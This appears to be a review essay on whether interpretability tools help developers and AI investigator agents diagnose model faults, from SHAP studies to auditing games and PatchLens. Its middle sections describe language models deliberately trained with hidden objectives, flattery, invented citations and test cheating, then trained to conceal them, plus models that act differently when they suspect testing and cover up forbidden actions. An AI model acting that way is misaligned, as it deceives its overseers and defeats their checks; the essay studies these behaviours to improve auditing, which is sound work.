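| Group | Faults found | False alarms on sound models | Minutes per model |
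|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40% | 15% | 17 |
| Placebo charts | 45% | 25% | 14 |
| SHAP charts | 60% | 35% | 12 |

Faults found rise by 20 points with SHAP compared with no tool. The placebo accounts for 5 of those points, so the other 15 come from the content of the charts. But false alarms also rise by 20 points, so part of the gain may come from people growing more suspicious of every model. This would not show up in a study that counted only the faults found.

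Whether the bank should use SHAP depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. Half of the models in the study are faulty, but in practice it may be only one in ten. Out of 100 models, data scientists without a tool would then miss six of the 10 faults and raise 13.5 false alarms on average. With SHAP, they would miss four and raise 31.5. SHAP therefore prevents two missed faults but adds 18 false alarms. Ignoring the roughly eight hours of reviewing time it saves, SHAP is worth using only if a missed fault costs the bank more than nine times as much as a false alarm.

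## Tools that read the internals of language models

In the imagined bank study, researchers plant faults in loan models and count how many faults people find with and without a tool. Researchers run similar tests, called auditing games, on language models. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether investigators who aren't told the details can work them out. Many of the tools in these games use the model's internal activity, or activations.

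### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, so pleasing them can mean giving worse answers. The researchers then trained the model not to admit its objective.

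Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could inspect its internals and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

Access to more than the model's answers seems to have helped a great deal. It is harder to say how much interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, where a strange pattern can reveal an objective. The sample was also small, with four teams and one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeating the game with the same people wouldn't help, because they would already know the answer. Comparing a dozen tools would require new teams for each one.

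### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an investigator agent, an AI system that uses tools to examine another model. They also built many more models for it to examine by hiding 14 behaviours in versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

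They taught each behaviour with either chat transcripts that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained each version not to admit the behaviour. A milder method showed the model answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and a stronger one also used its earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

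The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool, and five of these tools used the model's internals:

- a sparse autoencoder
- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- the logit lens, which turns the activity in a middle layer into the words the model would be likely to produce from there
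- two kinds of steering, which add a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards confessing, and return the altered answer beside the normal one

The other seven tools worked by prompting the model. For three of them, the agent had to write its own prompts. Three more were automated versions, in which a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers together. The last gave the agent transcripts from Petri, a program that tests a model in invented scenarios and flags worrying responses.

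At the end of each run the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on every model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three prompting tools, with prompts of its own | 34.5–35.0% |
| An automated version of one of those tools | 51.6–58.0% |
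| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool, one of the automated ones, succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs. Most of its advantage came from the models that had learned from documents, where it succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained them to hide the behaviour. These figures imply a success rate of only about 31 percent on the models that had learned from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool's format resembles the documents, so it may have worked partly because it matched how they had built those models.

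The five tools that use internals also did better on some models than on others:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change in success, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Milder | about +1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all 56 models, the change in success is close to zero, partly because steering towards honesty did so badly. Without it, the other four tools would have raised success by about 3 points. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

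Sparse autoencoders did make a large difference on one model, which voices doubts about regulating AI whenever a user brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the tool returned features labelled with topics such as AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the model about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the automated prompting tools. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools. All 12 had the milder training against confession, which might help to explain why the tools did better on models of that kind.

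The scoring was generous, since an agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right and wrong guesses weren't penalised. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results also can't show how often a tool would lead an agent to report one in a model that has none. In the bank's imagined study, whether SHAP was worth using depended on such false alarms.

### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can return the right clue without helping the agent that receives it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

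In two-thirds of the runs that offered a manual prompting tool, the agent never tried it. On the behaviours that the automated version reliably uncovered in document-trained models, agents with the manual version succeeded only about 15 percent of the time. Agents also wrote cautious prompts that drew out much the same answers as ordinary chat would have. The automated versions probably did better because they didn't depend on the agent to write good prompts and keep trying.

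Noise can also distract an agent. Many of Petri's scenarios involve high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The summaries helped with models that agree with users who are wrong, where success rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41. They hurt with models that withhold information to protect animals, where success fell from 60 runs to 37. Steering models towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those faults.

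Even when an agent has good evidence, it may not form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the cause, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the model was cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery.

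Data scientists made similar mistakes with SHAP and GAM charts. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, the charts showed a spike at age 38, but some participants did not question it.

Better presentation can make these tools more useful. Their raw output was too long and noisy for agents to use, so the researchers filtered it in several stages. For the sparse autoencoder, they had a language model discard the places in the text where the active features had no common theme. Non-specialists would presumably need at least as much filtering.

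### Predicting what an edit will do

In practice, a developer often starts with odd behaviour she has already seen and wants to know its cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help developers find such causes.

The researchers first needed examples of model behaviour with a known cause, so they built a program called CHIVE to find them. In one example, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". Given 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that the range was 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE changed only the parameter names, to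 "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled it.

CHIVE finds such cases by running a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour and then tests possible causes, usually by editing the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and generating 30 new responses to each edited prompt. An investigation costs about $2.

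Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The students tested by Hase and Bansal did a similar task with edited film reviews. Karvonen and colleagues had already measured the edits' effects. They kept edits that had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, as clear examples of an effect, and edits that had changed it by no more than 15, as examples of no effect.

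Some of the agents saw only the conversation and the edit. Others could also query an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, the tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that describes activations in sentences. To check that the result didn't depend on one agent, the researchers repeated the test with models from OpenAI and Google. The table shows how well each agent separated the edits that mattered from those that didn't, across 1,294 cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance):

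| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the conversation alone, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller model under study, and it didn't change when the researchers let the agents use the tools more often or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. All four researchers had helped to develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

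The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behaviour. A description stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour in only 3 cases (0.6 percent). A search of the descriptions for every word in the conversations raised the figure only to 1.2 percent, so the agents hadn't just looked in the wrong places.

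Vaguer hints appeared for 47 percent of the edits that mattered but also for 30 percent of those that didn't, and they added almost nothing to what an agent could work out from the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found the themes of these descriptions mostly right, but a correct theme is evidently not enough to identify a cause. Barez and colleagues similarly warn, about older methods, that researchers need to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding a piece of information in a network.

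The descriptions changed the agents' answers. In one case the researchers highlight, a user pasted in code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from compiled software. Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising the code. The descriptions mentioned that trick throughout and never mentioned decompilers, so the agent correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the explanation and would repeat it if shown the expression alone.

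In another case the descriptions misled the agent. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel of a streamer called xQc. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt, but the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous example. An agent without the descriptions judged the case correctly because it noticed where the name came from.

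Overall, the natural-language autoencoder made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had one.

### What the test leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. They chose the task because its answers can be checked. They argue that a tool that fails here probably won't do better on harder questions, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested. That argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the two kinds of question require similar information. A model's suspicion might be easier to read from its activations than the reason it misread a function.

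It is also unclear how high a perfect tool would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The cases involved fairly frequent behaviour with a clear cause in the prompt. All three tools read activations, but the connection they miss between cause and behaviour may lie in the model's weights, or in the activations in a form that current tools don't detect.

The results seem to conflict with the auditing games, in which similar tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Training a model on one narrow quirk leaves traces in its activations that are unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can look for a topic that appears in the tool's output but not in the prompt. This method fails when the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter's name, because everything the tool shows seems to belong there. Sheshadri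 and colleagues similarly note that their own models may be easier to audit than models whose faults develop gradually in normal training.

The test also excluded tools that change a model's activations, because using one would come close to running the edit. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) used such a tool on a fault that nobody had planted. A small language model browsing live websites tried to use something that wasn't on the page, such as a search box, in about a third of its 2,071 actions.

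They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict these mistakes before the model had written anything, and it scored 0.80 on the same scale. They then steered the model's activations in the direction the probe had found, which corrected 85 percent of the mistakes but turned 7 percent of the valid actions into mistakes. In 1,000 actions with 326 mistakes, steering would fix about 277 and introduce about 47 new ones, leaving about 96 in total.

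This is a large improvement, but the researchers still couldn't say why the model made the mistakes. The parts of the prompt that mattered varied from case to case, and sparse autoencoders gave no interpretable features that explained the errors. Steering also lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. A developer who doesn't know the cause can't tell in advance which changes to her website or prompt will break the fix.

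Models can also be trained to explain themselves. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal and became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. A different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so the models don't seem to have had special access to their own workings. Training them to write out their reasons worked less well. This helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

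### AI agents as stand-ins for people

The AuditBench experiments took 11,648 investigations, more than any research group could hire people to do. Agents are cheap and start each run with no memory of the last, so researchers can change a single tool and repeat the whole experiment. Repeating it for every small design decision is still impractical, so while developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used quicker checks that tested only whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour.

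It is unclear whether these results apply to people. Agents and data scientists both neglect useful tools and follow misleading ones, but they may do so for different reasons. Some of the data scientists trusted SHAP because it was popular, and others settled for the first reasonable answer because looking further took effort. An agent doesn't get tired in the same way. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, a single query to the sparse autoencoder could return 480 labels (15 for each of 32 places in the text), and the agent could make five such queries. Few people would read all the labels, though a person who did might notice something the agent had missed.

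The same tool can also affect agents differently. The natural-language autoencoder hardly affected Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but sharply lowered Gemini's score. A test with one agent is therefore weak evidence about how a tool would affect people. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the tool-to-agent gap to narrow as agents improve, which would make agents more useful as investigators but possibly less like the people they stand in for.

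The model that Marks and colleagues built is one of the few that both people and agents have investigated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with the natural-language autoencoder identified the root of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data. Even if agents and people succeeded equally often on this model, they might fail for different reasons. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same tools and models and compare their mistakes.

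Until then, agents are more useful for rejecting tools than for approving them. If a tool's output almost never states what caused a behaviour, as in the CHIVE result, people won't find the cause stated there either. But a tool that helps an agent may return far too much text for a person to read, or text that a person would misread.

AI agents are the actual users of some tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour as one of the company's three ways of checking its models. Anthropic uses an AI investigator to review test transcripts with interpretability tools. When an agent does the work in practice, an experiment with agents is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call an application-grounded test, although people still have to interpret the agent's report.

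### Audits before release

The clearest example of a tool helping developers fix a model is from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the natural-language autoencoder to describe the model's activity during these conversations. The idea that the user's first language was really Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions, well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore checked the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

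The developers traced a puzzling output to a correctable fault in the data, which they confirmed by looking at the data itself. They might have found it without the tool, though. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. One model included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. Results were similar for the paper's three other case studies. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have contained hints. The tool may also have helped the developers decide which explanation to check first. Still, asking a chatbot for hypotheses before using a tool takes little effort.

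Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents its method's readable sentences as an advance on the outputs of sparse autoencoders, which "don't speak for themselves". Readable output saves developers work but also makes a false description easier to accept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text, since these are more likely to be true.

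They also tested one description by editing it. In the middle of a rhyming couplet, the tool's description of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned "rabbit" as the likely final word. The researchers changed the references to rabbits to mice, converted the edited description back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. The second line then ended in "mouse" or a similar word about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured, though imperfectly, something the model was using.

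Developers have no such check on some of the questions they most want to answer, such as whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on this question in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a major influence on his team at Google DeepMind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. They found these signs more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. We would expect both results if the tool works, but developers can't tell from them whether it is right about a particular conversation.

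Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability research, outside testing and reviews of internal transcripts to assess the model before release. An investigator agent with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from automated tests, and a second model scored them. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the model's internal activity linked its suspicion that it was being tested to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

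cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the direction isn't obvious. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being tested were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would guess.

The scores also depend on a link between a state inside the model and a choice it made. The tools' outputs in the CHIVE test almost never included such links, so the investigator or the scoring model presumably had to infer many of the links behind these scores. Anthropic's internal tools may be better than the public ones that Karvonen and colleagues tested on much smaller models, and a comparison between models could still be informative if the same errors affected all of them. But 43 percent is better read as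 a sign that suspicion is increasing than as a count of the choices that suspicion caused.

Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved their interpretability research towards practical problems of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards work whose progress can be measured. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how models work, and now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

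One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that developers need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

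According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on finding which parts of the situation drove the model's decision. This is close to the question in the CHIVE test, where the tools added nothing to a careful reading of the conversation. If investigators can recreate the situation, they can edit it and run the model again, as CHIVE does. When they can't recreate it, they need the tools most, but nobody can check the answer.

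## Designing tools around developers' work

Many of the failures described so far happened after the tool had produced accurate or useful output. The SHAP scores for the census data were accurate, but data scientists mistook them for predictions. AI investigators had useful clues but never tested them, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. A more faithful method would not have prevented either mistake, so some researchers have worked on the tools' design instead.

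*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) lists four principles of human-centred design: build around real people and their needs, solve the core problem, treat everything as part of a connected system, and keep testing prototypes. Applying these principles to interpretability tools leads to several changes, some better supported by evidence than others.

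### Starting from a stated question and user

An article in ACM Queue argues that researchers build interpretability methods to meet narrow technical objectives but claim broad and often vague uses for them. Tool makers could avoid this by writing down who will use a tool and what question it should help them answer. For example, they can test whether a tool helps a bank's data scientists find badly recorded columns, but the claim that it "makes models transparent" is too vague to test.

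Naming a user isn't enough, though. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) asked 124 students on a graduate software and machine-learning course to write explanations for an imagined phone app. The app grades photographs of the eye from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages sight, and nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and people's homes. Each student received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Three were a sentence long, and three added detailed requirements, such as language a 14-year-old could read. Some versions gave the purpose as preserving people's dignity, some as helping people work with AI, and some gave no purpose.

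The students chose their own audiences, and 81 percent chose medical staff and 48 percent patients. Almost all supplied an image of the eye on which a method such as Anchor or LIME had marked the influential areas, often without saying how to read it. Most also reported Cohen's kappa, a statistic that few patients would recognise. The researchers judged 2 percent of the explanations clear and accessible to end users, and neither the detailed policy nor its purpose detectably changed this figure. Thirty-one students claimed to have evidence that their explanations met the standard, and the researchers agreed with two of them.

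The researchers didn't test the explanations on nurses or patients, and they may have judged them more strictly than ordinary readers would because they had interviewed clinicians and makers of screening devices. The explanations were also homework, and the students' grades depended on discussing the policy, not on meeting it. Still, a more lenient judge would probably have rejected most of them too. The students had chosen an audience without meeting anybody in it. Abba Omar and colleagues recommend that students interview users and test drafts on them, but they haven't tried this yet. People who make interpretability tools can have just as little contact with the developers who use them.

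Hohman, Head and colleagues narrowed that gap by designing *Gamut*, a visual tool for exploring models, over repeated rounds with machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) designed *PatchLens* to let people with no background in AI research look inside large language models. They began with a workshop where they watched 13 philosophy graduate students try the logit lens, a tool that turns activity in a model's middle layers into words. Researchers usually display its results as a heatmap, but ten of the students knew little or nothing about heatmaps. PatchLens therefore shows a grid of words, with a row for each piece of the prompt and a column for each layer.

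Nine people gave an early version an average usability score of 51.9 out of 100, where 68 counts as acceptable. The designers then added instructions inside the program, and the revised version scored 59.1 in a larger study. The two studies had different users, so the revisions may not explain the rise. Users of the early version also said the screen was crowded, but the designers kept it that way so that people could see all the layers at once. Users of the revised version complained about the layout again.

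### Letting users follow up and compare

A developer who gets an answer from a tool usually has another question, such as why the model didn't choose something else. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, 2021) built a tool with several views of the same prediction and watched ten machine-learning practitioners use it. The model sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle, using 59 facts about each article. The tool could show these facts individually or in groups.

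All ten practitioners switched between the two views. They used the groups for an overview and the single facts to see exactly what had driven the prediction. Afterwards, they most often asked for easier switching, because each change of view meant running code again.

PatchLens also lets people change the model's internal activity. Suppose a user enters "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The user can drag a cell from the first sentence's grid onto the matching cell in the second grid. PatchLens then reruns the second sentence with the activity at that point copied from the first run, a technique called activation patching. If the user picked the right cell, the model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris".

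In the larger study, 61 people without formal training in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a small language model works. Twenty-one of the 32 people who used PatchLens wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Many of them adapted questions from the tutorial. One exercise mentions a favourite colour that the user never stated, to show that a model has only the information in its prompt. One person adapted this to ask about their mother's name, which they claimed to have told the model the day before.

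Both tools accepted any text, so the difference probably came from the tutorial, which gave PatchLens users examples of questions to ask. Transformer Explainer also opens with a sentence already entered, and nine of its users ran no prompts. Asking more questions didn't lead to better scores on a knowledge test, as described below. The 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues similarly found that interactive tools did no better than static charts. Being able to ask follow-up questions may help only people who know what to ask.

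### Slowing down snap judgements

A chart that shows everything at once invites people to take the longest bar as the answer. The tool by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues can instead explain a prediction in steps. It uses a measure from statistics called weight of evidence, which is how strongly a fact favours one possibility over another:

log(odds after seeing the fact) = log(odds before) + weight of evidence.

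Suppose 80 percent of people with flu have a fever, compared with 40 percent of people without it. A fever is twice as likely with flu, so it doubles the odds of flu, and its weight of evidence is log 2, or about 0.69. In a clinic where one patient in ten has flu, a fever raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 18 percent. During an epidemic in which half of the patients have flu, a fever raises the probability to 67 percent.

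When there are many possible answers, the tool rules them out in groups. For example, it might first show why a patient's symptoms point to a viral disease instead of a bacterial one, and then why they point to flu instead of other viruses. In the study, seven of the ten practitioners used these steps to correctly answer questions about why the model had rejected certain categories. One said that without the steps, "I wouldn't have thought twice" about a group of features that separated two categories.

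That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and the researchers wrote the questions so that only the step-by-step view could answer them precisely. They also didn't measure whether people thought longer or caught more errors. The apartment experiments provide better evidence for slowing people down, because seeing the formula did no harm once people had priced the apartments themselves. Those participants were members of the public, so nobody has shown that the same delay would help a data scientist find a faulty column.

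### Teaching the method inside the tool

The ten practitioners who used the weight-of-evidence tool had between one and 20 years' experience and took a 40-minute tutorial first. Seven still struggled with prior class probabilities, the "odds before" in the formula. They spent about a third of the tutorial on this topic, and most ended up ignoring the probabilities or using them wrongly. Someone who ignores them would draw the same conclusion from the fever in both clinics. Two practitioners also confused negative weights with negative feature values and gave wrong answers as a result.

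Most of the practitioners could still answer the main study's questions, perhaps because the tool displayed the probabilities. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer more accurately. The tutorial may have helped, or careful people may both take longer and answer more accurately.

Experienced users need teaching too. In *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company, then showed early designs to seven practitioners. They conclude that people who call themselves experts are "perpetual intermediates", who benefit from regular instruction within their work however much experience they have. This fits the data scientists who over-trusted SHAP after years of using machine learning. However, the phrase is based on sessions with only seven people, and the study didn't test whether instruction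 improved practitioners' work. Different users may also want different kinds of help. Naqvi and colleagues watched people explore the Titanic data and found that novices were curious and experts wanted to be efficient. They suggest that tools should encourage novices to reason more like experts without losing that curiosity.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web program that analyses a language model in three ways and has a second model write an explanation of each chart. Eidt and Feldhus tested it with 18 computer-science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis. Novices averaged 95 percent, people with some experience 98 percent and the most experienced 100 percent.

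Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the explanations helped novices catch up. But everyone scored so highly that the questions may have been easy, and nobody answered them without the explanations. The students also often relied on the researcher running the session for context, and a developer working alone would not have that help.

The PatchLens study compared the tool with Transformer Explainer, and the result was inconclusive. PatchLens users correctly answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions about language models, against 8.66 for Transformer Explainer users. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 2.8 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favour of PatchLens. Transformer Explainer users were already more interested in learning about AI, but adjusting for this didn't remove the gap. The researchers didn't test participants beforehand,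 so they can't say how much anyone learned.

PatchLens users found the work slightly less demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 against 8 for Transformer Explainer users. They complained more often about operating the program (35 percent against 10), while Transformer Explainer users complained more often about jargon and missing background knowledge (45 percent against 10). PatchLens teaches almost no technical vocabulary. This makes it easier to start, but it may have lowered its users' scores, because the answer options for one question all mentioned a model's "weights", a term the PatchLens lessons never use. Tool makers have to decide which terms their users will need later. A developer who will read research papers needs more of them than someone who wants a rough idea of how chatbots work.

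### Showing what a result does not establish

When a PatchLens user gets the model to place the Colosseum in Paris, the result shows that the copied activity was enough to change the answer to that one sentence. It does not show that the model stores the location only there, or that the same cell would matter for another landmark. Researchers repeat the experiment across many layers and prompts before drawing such conclusions, but a beginner may stop after one result. In the workshop, nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting in the model but couldn't tell how general it was.

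Lincroft and colleagues aimed to put each technique's limits beside its results, where people would read them. They say the current version only partly does this. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly (57 percent against 67). Both differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that an engaging tool can make people feel they understand more than they do.

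ELIA splits each of its written explanations into separate claims, checks them against the data behind the chart, and labels them as verified or contradicted. For one of its methods, nine of 68 claims failed the check. Developers could use these labels to decide what to ignore, though the model that wrote the explanations also checks some of the claims. Because the check compares the words with the chart, a verified explanation of an unfaithful chart would still be misleading.

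The clearest proposal is probably Günther and colleagues' explanation card for SHAP plots. None of these studies compared the same tool with and without its warnings. Developers still have reason to want the warnings, since they take little effort and address common mistakes.

### What the studies measured

| Study | Participants | Understanding | Opinions and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and colleagues | 10 practitioners | Answers about a model, marked against a key; no comparison group | Interviews about the tool |
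| Ashtari and colleagues | 18 practitioners, then 7 | Not tested | Practitioners' accounts of their work and reactions to early designs |
| Abba Omar and colleagues | 124 students | Researchers judged the explanations; no end users took part | Students' reflections on the task |
| Eidt and Feldhus | 18 undergraduates | Nine multiple-choice questions; no comparison group | Ratings of clarity, ease of use and plausibility |
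| Lincroft and colleagues | 61 non-experts | Thirteen multiple-choice questions, compared with a rival tool | Ratings of usability, interest and mental demand |

ELIA's users preferred its interactive views, and all ten practitioners appreciated the weight-of-evidence tutorial. These findings about satisfaction show that people might be willing to use a tool, though not all ten practitioners expected to add it to their work, and some of the most experienced already had their own ways of checking predictions. Only the PatchLens study compared its users' understanding with that of people using something else. None of the five studies tested whether a tool led anyone to repair a model or make a better decision about one.

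### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that such decisions should be a main test of interpretability research. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done, such as removing bad training data or overruling a prediction.

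They judge this on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work states an action. For the car-loan model, "this chart could help with data cleaning" is vague, while "mark the 800 phone customers' ages as missing and retrain" is concrete. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. The bank could validate its repair by checking whether the retrained model judges real 38-year-olds more accurately. An action can be concrete without being validated. For example, an unfaithful explanation could prompt a precise change that makes a model worse.

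Orgad and colleagues cite a robot-learning project by Agia and colleagues (2025) that scores well on both dimensions. The researchers used influence functions to find the demonstrations that were harming a robot's learning, and acted on the findings by changing which data they trained on. Their evidence was that the robot matched or beat the best earlier results with 33 percent of the original data.

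Some of the students who worked on the eye-screening app included a table of the patient groups for whom the model was less reliable, but gave medical staff no advice about those groups. Most also failed to point out that the model was least reliable when it gave a grade of 2. The tables were correct but not concrete, because they included no action for nurses to take, so there was nothing to validate. A student could have written "ask a specialist to check every eye graded 2", and a clinic could then have measured whether this reduced wrong diagnoses.

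Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler alternatives. They point to AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Karvonen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their test.

The hardest part of their definition to establish is that people would not have acted as they did without the tool. In the case of Claude's Russian replies, for example, the developers might have found the faulty training data anyway.

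### The case for research without a user

David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven work by arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. One of Orgad and colleagues' own examples supports him. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that stores facts under keys. They proposed no specific use for the idea, so it would have scored low on both dimensions, but other researchers later built on it to develop methods for editing facts inside a model without retraining it.

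Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree. They call exploratory work essential and say that actionability should be a yardstick for the field, not an immediate requirement for every project. This answers Bau in principle, but reviewers and funders may still treat the yardstick as a requirement. It would be fairer to judge work by what it claims. Researchers who say a tool helps developers should show that it does, while those who set out to describe how a model works should only have to show that the description is right.

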